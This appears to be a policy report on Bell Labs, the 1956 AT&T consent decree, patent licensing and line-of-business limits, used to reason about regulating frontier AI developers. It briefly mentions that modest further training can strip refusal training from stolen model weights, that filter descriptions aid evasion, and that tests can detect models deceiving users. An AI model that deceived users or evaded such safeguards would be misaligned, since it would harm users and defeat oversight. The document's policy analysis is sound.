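Observers disagreed about how much of Bell Labs' research had survived. Just before the laboratory's 75th anniversary, MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* described a resurgence after the cuts of the early 1990s, with scores of scientists still doing basic research. In Physics Today's *Bell Labs research regroups as parent Lucent shrinks*, researchers seemed happy to see their inventions used quickly, though a press officer was present when they spoke. By October 2008,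 two years after Lucent merged with Alcatel, only a few scientists remained in fundamental physics. In Physics Today's *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (2008), Dick Slusher, who had worked at Bell Labs for 41 years, said that for the first 30 the instruction had been to "Do good physics".

Long-term research therefore outlasted the monopoly by more than a decade, which counts against the idea that it depended directly on the licence fee. But it eventually declined as business worsened at a company whose customers could buy elsewhere. Other American companies were also cutting long-term research, so the end of AT&T's monopoly cannot explain all of the decline.

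### Would an AI developer spend protected revenue on safety?

Frontier AI developers have less secure funding than Bell Labs had. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers who can switch and on investors who can decline to invest more. Google DeepMind comes closer to Bell Labs, because Google can fund it with advertising profits.

AI developers also have more reason than Bell Labs did to keep their methods secret. Bell Labs scientists published about 2,000 papers a year, and many of their discoveries had no commercial use for a company confined to telephone service. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Developers still publish safety tests and some of their research. Penzias said that Bell Labs had to let good scientists publish in order to keep them, and AI developers might continue to publish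 partly for the same reason.

Much less is public about what developers spend on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team leading that work in May 2024. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the research would have received a shrinking share of its total computing power. If a developer's computing power triples every year, 20 percent of today's supply is about 2 percent of the supply two years later. For 2025 and 2026, the large developers do not seem to have published audited figures for safety research, and accounting rules do not require them to separate it from other research, so outsiders cannot tell what share of spending goes to safety.

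A protected developer would probably do some safety research voluntarily, because it would want models that followed instructions and did not embarrass its customers, and because a good reputation would help it hire. Bell Labs chose its research in much the same way. Hannay said the company was generous in deciding what might be relevant to communications, and its researchers studied astrophysics and psychology as well as switches. But it excluded experimental high-energy physics, and the size of each effort roughly followed its expected value to the Bell System.

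Some safety research has no such value to the company that pays for it. A study might show that a profitable model is too dangerous to release, or that a competitor's slower method is safer. AT&T had a similar conflict of interest over Hickman's machine and stopped the research. Its managers could make that decision without malice if they believed the invention would damage the telephone business. Nobody outside the company knew enough to object.

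Protected revenue would help an AI developer afford safety research, but the developer could still spend the money on faster chips or larger models. One way to set money aside for safety research would be a fee modelled on Bell's licence fee. In the Bell System, research received up to about 0.75 percent of the operating companies' revenue. OpenAI had passed $25 billion in annualised revenue by March 2026, and 0.75 percent of $25 billion would be about $190 million a year. A legislature could choose a higher rate, and the fund would grow with the company's revenue.

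But a levy guarantees only the amount of funding. OTA warned that if Bell Labs moved all its basic science money to applied projects, the total recorded as "research" might stay the same. It suggested watching other signs, including the number of papers, the quality of the journals, how often other scientists cited the papers and whether the laboratory could keep good researchers. A regulator could do the same for safety research, although counting papers would miss any findings a developer chose to hide.

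Bellcore shows a problem with letting the companies that fund research control it. Its seven owners all contributed to certain core projects, but each could limit its spending on other projects that it did not expect to help its own business. If AI developers funded a joint safety laboratory on those terms, each could refuse to pay for the studies most likely to delay its products.

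## Patent licensing under the 1956 consent decree

Until 1956 AT&T could choose which companies used Bell Labs' inventions and what they paid for them. The consent decree that a federal court approved on 24 January of that year required AT&T to license its patents to nearly anyone who applied, and to charge nothing for thousands of those patents. The Department of Justice had sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but it accepted the patent licences and limits on AT&T's other businesses instead.

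### How the 1949 suit ended

Holmes Baldridge, a senior antitrust lawyer at the Department of Justice, later told Congress that the 1949 suit had been largely his own project. According to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*, he had been chief counsel to the FCC's telephone investigation in the 1930s and was frustrated that nobody had acted on its conclusions. His complaint asked the court to make AT&T sell Western Electric, which would be split into three competing manufacturers. It also asked that AT&T be required to buy its equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents to all applicants.

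The case hardly moved for the next four years. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Labs asked the Secretary of Defense to help suspend it. Judge Greene wrote in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983) that the Attorney General refused, but Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues say in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), an economic study of the decree, that AT&T got the suspension. Either way, AT&T was still answering the government's 1951 requests for evidence in the spring of 1953.

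The Defense Department had its own reasons to help AT&T. The company built missiles and managed Sandia National Laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons, and Bell Labs had helped invent the Allies' radar in the Second World War.

The Eisenhower administration was more willing to settle. On 27 June 1953 the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel, T. B. Price, at a judicial conference in West Virginia. By Price's account, Brownell wanted to "get rid of the case" and suggested that AT&T find practices it could give up "with no real injury" to its business. Price wrote his memorandum in March 1954, more than eight months after the meeting, and he was not a neutral witness. But both sides then behaved much as he described. Greene notes that AT&T drafted the letter in which Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told Brownell that losing Western Electric would disrupt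 critical defence projects.

In June 1954 AT&T gave the Department of Justice a list of concessions it could accept. The only major one was to license all its patents at reasonable royalties. A month earlier Stanley Barnes, who ran the Antitrust Division, had called such licensing "only good window dressing" because Western Electric's position in telephone equipment was already too strong for competitors to catch up. In December 1955 the department nevertheless agreed to consider a decree like the one AT&T had suggested. The final terms went further than AT&T's list by making existing patents royalty-free and confining the company to communications.

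The Department of Justice had also asked the FCC for advice that autumn. Bernard Strassburg, an FCC lawyer, drafted a reply describing the commission's powers over AT&T's rates. According to History of Computer Communications, the commissioners cut two paragraphs from it. In one, Strassburg had acknowledged that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them. In the other, he had noted that the FCC could use its powers only as far as its resources allowed. The department therefore settled without an official warning that the FCC could not do the job the settlement left to it.

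Judge Thomas Meaney approved the decree after a brief hearing without testimony, relying on Brownell's recommendation. According to Broadcasting Telecasting's *IBM, AT&T Agree to Release Patents; RCA Licensing Setup May Be Next* (1956), AT&T's president, Cleo Craig, called the terms "severe". But he was pleased that manufacturing, research and telephone service would stay together.

Investors do not seem to have found the terms severe. Watzinger and colleagues found that AT&T's shares outperformed those of other companies in the Dow Jones index by about 11 percent in early 1954. Much of the rise coincided with the date of Price's memorandum, but that was an AT&T document that investors may not have seen, so the shares may have risen for some other reason. The announcement of the decree two years later barely affected the share price.

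The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Consent Decree Program of the Department of Justice* (1958) records that an antitrust subcommittee began investigating the settlement in 1957 and opened hearings in March 1958. The subcommittee's report of January 1959 called the decree "devoid of merit" as a way to achieve the purposes of the antitrust laws, because Western Electric remained the Bell System's exclusive supplier. One witness said that a licence to make telephone equipment was useless to a manufacturer without buyers. Barnes answered that confining AT&T to a regulated market was enough to prevent excessive prices and stop it from shutting out other suppliers.

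The subcommittee was right about telephone equipment. It also foresaw that the patents would help manufacturers in unrelated fields, but it gave the decree little credit for this.

### Which patents were free

Accounts of the royalty terms conflict. Greene wrote that AT&T had to license its patents for "appropriate royalties", and *History of Computer Communications* also describes a reasonable royalty. *Broadcasting Telecasting* reported within a week of the settlement that about 8,600 patents would be royalty-free and that AT&T could charge a reasonable rate for the rest. The published version of the study by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), says that all existing patents were royalty-free.

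The date a patent was issued explains most of the disagreement over whether licences were free. AT&T had to license patents free of charge if they were issued before the decree, but could ask a reasonable royalty for later ones. Patents then lasted 17 years from issue, so the last of the royalty-free ones expired by January 1973. A judge writing in the 1980s would have seen only licences that carried a royalty.

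| Patents | Applicant | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| Issued before the decree | Anyone except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse | None |
| Issued before the decree | General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse | Terms of their existing cross-licences |
| Issued after the decree | Anyone | Reasonable |
| Patents of Teletypesetter Corporation, whenever issued | Anyone | No duty to license |

General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse already shared patents with AT&T under a 1932 pact known as the B-2 agreement. The Department of Justice accused the four companies of using it to divide up the electronics business. Broadcasting Telecasting counted 8,600 AT&T patents under that agreement. The economists' count of 7,820 is probably better, because they took it from a list of patent numbers that AT&T's critics in Congress published in 1958.

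To get even the free patents, a company had to license its own patents to AT&T for a reasonable fee. An established manufacturer might therefore have to license valuable patents, while a new company with no patents had nothing to license.

Judge Biunno gave the fullest judicial summary of the procedure in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.* (1981). An applicant could request a licence to one, several or all of the patents. AT&T had to grant a non-exclusive licence, and could not limit how much the licensee produced or dictate what it charged. If the two sides could not agree on a royalty, either could ask the federal court in New Jersey to set one. The court could also set an interim rate while it decided. In 1980, an applicant seeking a licence to patents on modems, the devices that let computers communicate over telephone lines, asked it to do so.

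Before the decree, AT&T charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, and its "reasonable" rates afterwards were much the same. For new patents, the main change was that AT&T could no longer refuse a licence. The decree also barred AT&T from buying other people's patents unless the court found that AT&T could not otherwise get reasonable terms.

A patent often leaves out the practical knowledge needed to make the product. The decree therefore required AT&T to supply licensees with manufacturing drawings, material specifications and test requirements for a reasonable charge. This duty was narrower than the duty to license, because AT&T owed technical information only to licensees based in the United States and free of foreign control, and any federal department could restrict it on national security grounds.

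From 1956 until 1981, most of the activity in the court's file concerned patents. License applicants could complain to a judge and had a financial reason to do so, so the government did not have to detect every breach itself. AT&T still found a way to exploit the cut-off date of 24 January 1956, because any patent it could delay past that date would earn royalties. From the first half of 1955, when AT&T probably knew the outline of the settlement, its pending patents began to take longer to issue than other companies' did.

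### Did free patents lead to more invention?

Watzinger, Fackler and two co-authors tried to measure what other inventors did with the free patents by counting citations, the references in a new patent to the earlier ones it builds on. Companies still had to cite a Bell patent after it became free, so citations could serve as a rough count of inventions that used Bell's work. The detailed figures below come from their 2017 working paper.

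The 7,820 patents were 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. For their main estimate, the economists used the 4,731 that the patent office had issued before 1949, since AT&T could not have changed these in response to the lawsuit. They matched 4,533 of them to 70,180 patents from other companies. Each comparison patent came from the same year and technology class as its Bell patent and had received the same number of citations up to 1949.

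From 1949 to 1954, Bell's patents and the comparison patents received citations at almost the same rate. Bell's patents began receiving more in 1955, when the *New York Times* first reported the settlement talks. The gap closed in 1960, by which time the average Bell patent in the sample had expired. Between 1955 and 1960, every 1,000 Bell patents received about 135 citations a year from other companies. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that they would have received about 115 without the decree, which implies an increase of 17 percent.

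If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree produced about 940 extra citations. The economists estimate that the additional inventions were worth at most $5.7 billion in today's money. This upper bound assumes that nobody would have made any of them without free access to Bell's patents.

Young and small inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. These were companies or individuals that had filed their first patent less than ten years earlier and had held fewer than ten patents before 1949. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. Before the decree, AT&T had preferred to trade licences with companies that had patents, so a start-up had little to offer it.

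The decree left out General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had access to Bell's patents, as did ITT. If Bell's technologies had simply become more popular in 1955, these four companies should also have cited them more often, but they did not. Departing Bell engineers do not explain the increase in citations either, because citations by former Bell inventors and their collaborators fell slightly, while those by unrelated inventors rose.

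### Why telephone equipment did not benefit

About 42 percent of the free patents were most useful for making telephone and telegraph equipment, the market that the 1949 suit had tried to open. But almost all of the extra citations came from outside that field, from makers of measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and even cars.

A patent licence let a manufacturer build a Bell telephone, but the Bell operating companies bought from Western Electric and would not connect other makers' telephones to their lines. Outside the telephone business, AT&T had no such control over customers, and the decree barred it from most other markets. An electronics start-up could therefore use Bell's technology without competing against AT&T.

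This explanation fits the pattern well, though it assumes that free patents would otherwise have been equally useful in every industry. The economists also considered whether good ideas in telephone technology had run out, but they found no sign of this, since Bell kept patenting telecommunications inventions at a healthy rate.

In both the 2017 working paper and the 2020 published article, the gains came from outside telecommunications. The working paper's abstract gives the 17 percent figure, attributes the gains to young and small companies, and includes the conclusion that compulsory licensing cannot end market foreclosure without changes to an industry's structure. The published article's abstract omits the percentage, the size of the companies, and that conclusion, and places more emphasis on the finding that the increase lasted.

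### What citations can miss

Patent examiners add some citations, so a citation does not prove that the inventor used or even knew about the earlier patent. Unpatented inventions do not appear in the citation data at all. The decree may also have changed how willing companies were to cite Bell. A manufacturer that used a Bell patent without permission in 1953 had a reason not to draw attention to it, and that reason disappeared when the patent became free. Some of the 17 percent could therefore come from companies citing Bell more openly, not from new invention. The check on General Electric and the others would not detect this, because they had licences all along.

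Counting new patents avoids that problem. Watzinger and colleagues compared 1,209 narrow technology fields that contained a free Bell patent with about 5,000 that did not. Patent applications by other companies rose about 25 percent more than expected in the fields with Bell patents, and stayed higher after those patents expired. Telecommunications fields also gained, but less than the others.

This result is less reliable than the 17 percent figure. Fields with Bell patents already had nearly ten applications a year, compared with about two in other fields, and the method assumes that both would have gained the same *number* of applications without the decree. Applications in the fields without Bell patents grew by about 24 percent. If the fields with Bell patents would have grown at that rate without the decree, its effect was about 6 percent, based on a rough calculation from the study's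 averages. The increase also began in 1953, well before the patents became free.

The evidence that licensing did not damage Bell Labs is somewhat better. Bell's citations of its own patents fell, but citations by others rose by more. Its staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and more of its research concerned communications, the one business it could still enter. But AT&T could recover research costs from telephone customers whether or not other companies used the results. A company without regulated income might cut research if it had to give the results away.

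### The transistor licences

AT&T began licensing the transistor, its most valuable invention, before the decree required it to. Bell Labs filed its main transistor patents in June 1948, while the government was preparing its suit. With the case pending, AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices or turning applicants away, so they offered everyone the same licence.

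In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course on transistor technology, which included a visit to Western Electric's factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Thirty companies then took licences. Each paid $25,000 in advance, which AT&T deducted from later royalties. AT&T set the royalty at 5 percent of the transistor's selling price in 1950 and lowered it to 2 percent in 1953. The 1956 consent decree required AT&T to drop the royalty for existing patents.

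With these dates, we can separate the effect of getting a licence from the effect of its price. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2022) found that use of the transistor spread dramatically after 1952, including into other technologies, and that both the licences and the courses were important. The later cut in royalties brought no further increase, and the paper concludes that access and teaching mattered more than the exact royalty rate.

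The 2017 working paper also found that citations to transistor-related patents rose by 52 percent after licensing began. It cautions against taking this number at face value, because the transistor was so unusual that no comparison patent could show how much attention it would have received without licensing.

The 1949 lawsuit probably contributed to the open licences, but it is hard to say how much. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, considered it one of the most important events in the early history of the commercial semiconductor industry. But one of the leaders of Bell's transistor work favoured sharing because Bell would benefit from advances made elsewhere. According to History of Computer Communications, the decree probably changed little, since AT&T already licensed liberally. If AT&T did license the transistor because it feared the suit, it did so while the government could still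 break it up, and the decree then removed that threat.

### What an AI developer could share

A government could ask a dominant AI developer for a similar patent licence, but this would probably achieve little because frontier developers mostly protect their work by keeping it secret. A competitor trying to match them needs computing power, data and know-how much more than patent rights.

Patents are also unusually safe to share. Anyone, including a foreign government, could read Bell's patents as soon as they were issued, so the decree removed the risk of a lawsuit without revealing anything new. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are secret, and anyone who obtains them can copy them in hours. Although a court can order a company to stop using a patent, it cannot be sure of recovering every copy of a model's weights.

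| What the developer shares | What the recipient still needs | Main benefit | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Know-how, data and computing power | Freedom from lawsuits | Very low, because the text is already public |
| Weights | Computers to run the model | Immediate competition and outside research | Very high, because nobody can recall a copy |
| Training methods | Computing power, data and engineers | More companies able to build frontier models | High, but slower to take effect |
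| Safety techniques | A model to use them on | Fewer unsafe models | Usually low, with some exceptions |

Sharing weights has the strongest economic case. In the earlier example of a market with 100 billion queries a year, two companies that each train a model spend $3 billion in total. If one instead licenses the other's weights and they split the market, they spend $2 billion. A royalty of one cent a query would divide the $1 billion training cost equally, and customers would still have two sellers.

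A court would find that royalty hard to set, because it would have to guess how many queries the model would ever answer and add an amount to cover the failed experiments behind it. If the rate were too low, nobody would want to pay to develop the next model. Delay would also hurt the applicant, since a frontier model loses much of its commercial value within months.

Every licensee would also be another place from which the weights could leak. Suppose 20 companies hold a copy, and each has a 5 percent chance of having it stolen in any year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 64 percent. The developer's refusal training would offer little protection after a theft, because researchers have shown that modest further training can remove it from a model whose weights they hold. A government could instead ask for access to a running model, which would leave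 the weights with the developer.

The case for sharing weights also depends on how far ahead the leader is. If open-weight models trail the frontier by about six months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, compulsory sharing would have the modest benefit of giving everyone what they are likely to get anyway six months sooner. The risk could be modest too, unless the newest model can do something dangerous that its predecessors could not. Defenders might then need those six months to prepare.

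Training methods are closer to the drawings and courses that AT&T gave its licensees. The transistor evidence suggests that a new technology depends on this kind of knowledge to spread, which makes methods more useful and more dangerous to share than patents. A recipient still needs enough computing power for a large training run, so fewer people could misuse a method than a set of weights. But a good method makes every later model cheaper to train, including models the original developer never sees.

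A regulator could copy the decree's rule on technical information and limit the sharing of AI methods to domestic companies, with a national security veto. This would slow their spread, though probably not for long. Engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs, as Gordon Teal did when he left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments in 1953. An engineer may also be able to explain an AI method in a short conversation, while a transistor factory needed equipment as well as instructions.

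Compulsory sharing looks most promising if it is limited to safety techniques, such as tests for dangerous abilities, ways to detect a model that is deceiving its users, and methods of protecting weights from theft. If one developer finds a better test, the public gains when every developer uses it. The developer usually loses little by sharing it, since few customers choose a model for the quality of its internal tests. A legal duty to share would also address Ball's concern that developers who exchange safety research risk breaking antitrust law.

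Some safety techniques are dangerous to publish. A thorough test of whether a model will help someone build biological weapons may contain the questions an attacker would ask, and a detailed description of a filter shows people how to evade it. Developers could share these techniques privately, with the government deciding who receives them. Other safety techniques also make models more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training models on human preferences, partly as safety work, and it later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots.

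This overlap would create disputes over what a developer has to share. A developer would want to call as little of its work as possible "safety", whereas under price regulation that rewarded safety spending it would want to call as much as possible "safety". When the New Jersey court settled disputes about royalties, it at least had earlier rates as a guide. A court deciding whether a training method is mainly for safety would need technical expertise that few judges have.

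The duty to license safety techniques could also discourage companies from developing them, since a developer might wait for a competitor to pay for the research. The decree's condition that licensees offer their own patents in return would help, because a developer that wanted other companies' techniques would have to share its own. The regulator could exempt small companies that had nothing to offer yet.

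The failure of licensing in telephone equipment matters less for sharing safety techniques than for sharing model weights or methods. A company that licensed a model would still have to reach customers, and might find that the dominant developer's partners controlled the cloud services and office software those customers used. A company that received a better safety test could use it on its own model immediately. It might need help to use the test well, so the developer might have to run courses for other companies' engineers, as AT&T did in 1952, as well as hand over documents.

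Any duty to share should avoid a single cut-off date. AT&T could collect royalties on its patents by delaying them for just a few months. An AI developer that had to share everything it had finished by a certain date could likewise delay finishing its best work until after that date. A continuing duty to disclose each technique within a fixed period after its first use would reduce the benefit of waiting, but the regulator would need access to internal records to know when the developer first used the technique.

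## Limits on business lines

The 1956 decree made AT&T's patents available to companies in almost every industry but barred AT&T from entering nearly all of those industries. Lawyers call this kind of ban, which confines a company to a defined field, a line-of-business restriction.

### What AT&T and Western Electric could do

The decree barred AT&T and its telephone subsidiaries from any business except common carrier communications services. Biunno explained in 1981 that the decree defined these as services whose charges were "subject to public regulation under the Communications Act of 1934". The definition depended on who regulated the charges and did not mention wires, switches or computers.

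There were seven exceptions:

- services for the federal government
- experiments to develop new communications services
- circuits for other common carriers
- advice and assistance to other carriers
- advertising in telephone directories
- private communications systems that customers were already leasing, for five years
- businesses "incidental" to providing communications services

The exception for the government let AT&T continue its missile and nuclear weapons work. The exception for "incidental" business could have become the widest, since the word has no clear limit.

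Western Electric could manufacture only the types of equipment that Bell companies used to provide telephone service. It could sell a telephone switch to an independent company, for example, but could not make television sets. The decree made small exceptions for factory machinery, scrap, government orders and the artificial larynx, which helps people who have lost theirs to speak. The decree also required Western Electric to keep accounts of what its equipment cost to make.

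These limits allowed the telephone business to change after 1956. Biunno pointed out that freezing it would have stopped Western Electric from making electronic switches and optical fibre. As the network adopted new technology, the range of business open to AT&T widened, and by the 1970s much of that technology was computing.

### Why confine a monopolist?

A regulated monopoly can use its customers' money to undercut competitors in another market. Suppose a telephone company also sells computers, and the two businesses make equal use of a laboratory that costs $60 million a year. If the company assigns $50 million of that cost to telephones, its regulator will let it charge telephone customers the extra $20 million. The company can then sell its computers for $20 million a year less than they cost without losing money. To catch this, the regulator would have to know what the laboratory's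 engineers worked on.

This form of cross-subsidy depends on price regulation. A monopolist that sets its own prices already charges whatever earns it the most, so moving costs between accounts would not let it charge more. It could still sell computers below cost, but its shareholders would pay for the loss. An AI developer with unregulated prices would therefore give a government less reason to worry about cross-subsidy than AT&T did.

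A company that controls a network its competitors need can discriminate against them whether or not its prices are regulated. It can connect them late, repair their lines slowly or design new equipment around its own products. A regulator could ban each of these practices, but would have to find them first. The company has little reason to discriminate if it has no product in the competitors' market.

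A line-of-business restriction deprives the restricted market of a competitor. AT&T was one of the few companies with the money and engineers to challenge IBM in computers, and the decree kept it from doing so.

### Unix

Unix was one invention that fell outside the permitted field. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing this operating system, the software that runs a computer's basic functions, at Bell Labs in 1969. AT&T could use it inside the telephone business, but its lawyers understood the decree to rule out selling it as an ordinary computer product, so the company licensed it instead. Universities paid little and received the source code, the program text that programmers can read and change, but no support from AT&T.

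Users therefore had to fix Unix themselves, which they could do because they had the source code, and they shared their improvements. The University of California, Berkeley, distributed its own version, which helped spread the internet's communication protocols to other universities. After the breakup, AT&T marketed Unix commercially, and licences became more expensive and restrictive.

The decree probably helped Unix spread, since AT&T had no computer business to protect by keeping the code secret. Unix was also unusually easy to move from one make of computer to another, so it might have done well under ordinary commercial terms. For AI, this kind of spread could be a drawback, because a developer that cannot sell a capability has less reason to guard it, even when it should be guarded.

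### The two Computer Inquiries

The FCC opened the first Computer Inquiry in 1966, as businesses were beginning to use distant computers over telephone lines. In 1971 it decided not to regulate data processing and required the larger telephone companies to sell it only through separate subsidiaries. The decision effectively barred AT&T from selling data processing, because the decree confined the company to regulated services.

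The FCC also recognised "hybrid" services, which combined communications with data processing, and planned to judge them by their main purpose. IBM and AT&T were soon in dispute over AT&T's Dataspeed 40/4, a terminal with a screen and some word-processing features. IBM objected that it was a data-processing machine, but the FCC let AT&T offer it as communications equipment, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

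In its second Computer Inquiry, decided in 1980, the FCC drew a new distinction between basic and enhanced services. Basic service, the transmission of information, stayed under traditional regulation. Enhanced service added computer processing, for example to store a message or change its content. The FCC stopped requiring companies to file tariffs, or official price lists, for enhanced services and for equipment in customers' homes and offices.

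AT&T could sell both, but only through a "fully separated subsidiary". The main conditions, which Biunno lists, were these:

- The subsidiary had its own officers, staff and marketing, and AT&T could not advertise or sell its products.
- It could not share computer capacity with AT&T's telephone companies, and its operations had to be physically separate from their transmission equipment.
- It developed or bought its own software.
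- It owned no transmission lines and used AT&T's network on the same terms as everyone else.
- The FCC had to approve its capital and accounting methods.
- Its earnings could not affect the rates AT&T charged for regulated services.

The conditions made it harder to hide shared costs, but AT&T still had a reason to favour the subsidiary because its profits went to AT&T's shareholders. Greene later wrote that if cross-subsidy was a problem, a separate subsidiary would not solve it.

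Biunno also expected the boundary between basic and enhanced service to change with time, and left the FCC to draw it. An answering machine that a customer bought and put on a desk counted as equipment, but with better technology the telephone company might do the same job more cheaply at its central office. The limits of AT&T's business could depend on a product's features. AT&T could probably sell a smoke alarm that called the fire station, but perhaps not one that only made a noise.

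### The 1981 ruling

The FCC ordered AT&T to sell telephones and enhanced services through the new subsidiary, without ordinary tariffs. The Department of Justice said that obeying the order would violate the decree. In the department's view, charges were "subject to public regulation" only if AT&T filed a tariff that stated them. On that reading, AT&T could not sell even ordinary telephones once the FCC stopped requiring tariffs for them.

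The FCC disagreed, arguing that it still had legal power over AT&T's charges and could choose to use competition to keep them reasonable. AT&T asked the New Jersey court that had approved the decree to decide which agency was right. Newspaper publishers, cable companies, burglar-alarm firms and data processors also filed papers, mostly because they feared competition from AT&T.

On 3 September 1981 Biunno ruled for AT&T, accepting the FCC's reading. Under the Communications Act the FCC could investigate any charge and set a different one, so the charges were subject to regulation whether or not AT&T filed a tariff, or price list. He added that the FCC could easily satisfy the Department of Justice by requiring a tariff that read "Going retail market price, but not less than cost."

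Such a tariff would have met the department's objection but controlled almost nothing. Biunno's reading fits the words of the decree better than the department's, because a charge can be subject to regulation before anyone regulates it. But his reading made the limit depend largely on how far the FCC's authority over communications extended. The Department of Justice had accepted the limit in 1956 instead of a breakup, and 25 years later the FCC could change it.

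AT&T created the subsidiary, American Bell, in June 1982, according to *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (Gilroy, 1984), a study for Congress. By then AT&T had agreed to a settlement that would abolish the decree.

### The 1974 suit

In 1974, the U.S. Department of Justice sought to make AT&T sell Western Electric and separate some or all of its long-distance business from the local companies. It also wanted Western Electric to give up some of its factories. As Gilroy explains, the case concerned three markets: long-distance service between cities, equipment on customers' premises, and the switching and transmission equipment that telephone companies bought. The department claimed that AT&T used its local telephone monopoly to hold back competitors in all three.

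The parties divided the case into 82 episodes, many large enough to be separate antitrust cases. The government called close to 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250. On 8 January 1982, less than two weeks before AT&T expected to finish its evidence, the two sides announced a settlement.

The government's 1949 suit had focused on separating Western Electric from AT&T, but the later settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric and made it give up the local companies. Greene thought this was the better choice because the government's evidence was strongest on long-distance service, and AT&T could have kept obstructing long-distance competitors even without Western Electric. He also accepted that Bell Labs benefited from its links to a manufacturer and a working network, which the settlement partly preserved.

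Greene considered an order that would forbid specific abuses and leave the Bell System whole. He rejected it because there was evidence that AT&T had spent thirty years moving from one anticompetitive practice to another as regulators, courts or new technology closed off each one. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T had testified that the agency had never been able to enforce the law effectively against the company. Court-appointed supervisors would have needed a staff like that bureau's, and Greene saw no reason to expect them to do better.

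### Which limits fell and which moved

AT&T spun off the local telephone business of its 22 wholly owned operating companies into seven independent regional companies. It kept long-distance service, Western Electric, Bell Labs and the telephones already in customers' homes. The Bell System had $150 billion in assets and almost a million employees in 1983. For the new AT&T in 1984, Gilroy gives estimates of $34.3 billion in assets and 373,000 employees.

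The settlement cancelled the 1956 limits on AT&T and placed similar limits on the regional companies, which now held the local monopolies.

| Business | AT&T under the 1956 decree | AT&T from 1984 | Regional companies from 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance service | Allowed | Allowed | Only within their local calling areas |
| Making telephone equipment | Only types the Bell System used | Allowed | Banned |
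| Selling telephones to customers | Only as a regulated business | Allowed | Allowed |
| Data processing | Banned unless regulated | Allowed | Banned |
| Electronic publishing | Banned unless regulated | Banned on its own lines for seven years | Banned |
| Printed Yellow Pages | Allowed | Transferred to the regional companies | Allowed |

Greene was responsible for three of these entries. More than 600 people and organisations commented on the settlement, and he refused to approve it without changes. The Department of Justice wanted to keep the regional companies out of every competitive market, arguing that any local monopolist would behave as the Bell System had. Greene instead asked whether there was a substantial possibility that a company would use its monopoly to impede competition in the particular market.

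That test did not justify banning the regional companies from publishing the Yellow Pages. A competing publisher did not need access to telephone lines to print a directory. The business also made large profits, so telephone customers were not subsidising it. Instead, directory profits subsidised telephone service, and California said that local telephone bills would have to rise by two dollars a month without them. Greene also let the regional companies sell telephones, because they were the sellers most likely to give AT&T serious competition.

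Judge Greene kept the ban on information services, which included data processing and electronic publishing. A regional company barred from selling these services would earn money by carrying other companies' services, so it would design its network to suit as many of them as possible. If it sold its own, it would have a reason to design the network to keep competitors out.

For AT&T, Greene added the ban on electronic publishing, which kept the company from supplying news or other information in which it had an interest. The industry was young, its companies were small, and late news was nearly worthless, so a few delays on AT&T's lines could ruin a competitor. AT&T could also learn about competitors' services from the traffic they sent through its network. Greene also worried that one company might come to control much of the country's news. He planned to lift the ban after seven years,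 and the court did so in 1989.

The bans on the regional companies lasted longer than opponents had hoped. The court lifted the ban on information services in 1991, and Congress replaced what remained of the decree in 1996. AT&T gained less from its new freedom than many people had expected. It bought the computer maker NCR in 1991 and spun it off at the end of 1996 after heavy losses. This suggests that the 1956 decree may have kept less competition out of the computer industry than AT&T's size implied, though AT&T might have done better if it had entered the business in the 1950s.

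### Selling models without competing with customers

A government could let a dominant AI developer sell access to its models but forbid it to sell products that compete with those of its customers. A developer that supplied a model to companies that make coding tools, for example, could not sell its own coding tool. This rule would go further than the ban on discrimination that Ramzanali and Wheeler propose, because the developer would have no competing product to favour.

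Greene's reasons for barring AT&T from electronic publishing apply well to AI developers that also sell applications. A developer may be able to learn which applications are succeeding from the requests customers send to its model, much as AT&T could learn from its competitors' traffic. It can give its own product a new model a few weeks early, or train the next model to work best with that product. If it had no applications of its own, it would earn more by making the model useful to as many other companies as possible.

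The line would probably blur first with agents. If a model only returns text, a customer has to build the software that opens files, runs code and checks the results. If the developer trains the model to do these things itself, it takes over much of the customer's business without launching a product. Answering machines raised the same problem once the telephone company could provide their function from the central office. A regulator could forbid such improvements and make the model worse for everyone, or allow them and make the restriction meaningless.

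The rule would also remove a strong competitor from each application market, including chatbots, which several leading developers sell directly to the public. Under Greene's test, this would be hard to justify while application companies could switch to another developer's model, but easier if only one developer had a model good enough for the job.

### One project to pre-train models

Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns general abilities from enormous amounts of text and other data. A reply to an essay by Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that a single Western project should do all frontier pre-training and assess the resulting models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products, sell access and check the safety of particular uses.

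The proposal would let only the project increase the computing power used in pre-training, to keep Western developers from racing to build larger models. It would also bar the project from selling products or lobbying politicians, so that the project would gain less power than a single company that sold advanced AI to the whole world. According to the proposal, a race with other countries could still continue, and more work is needed to show whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

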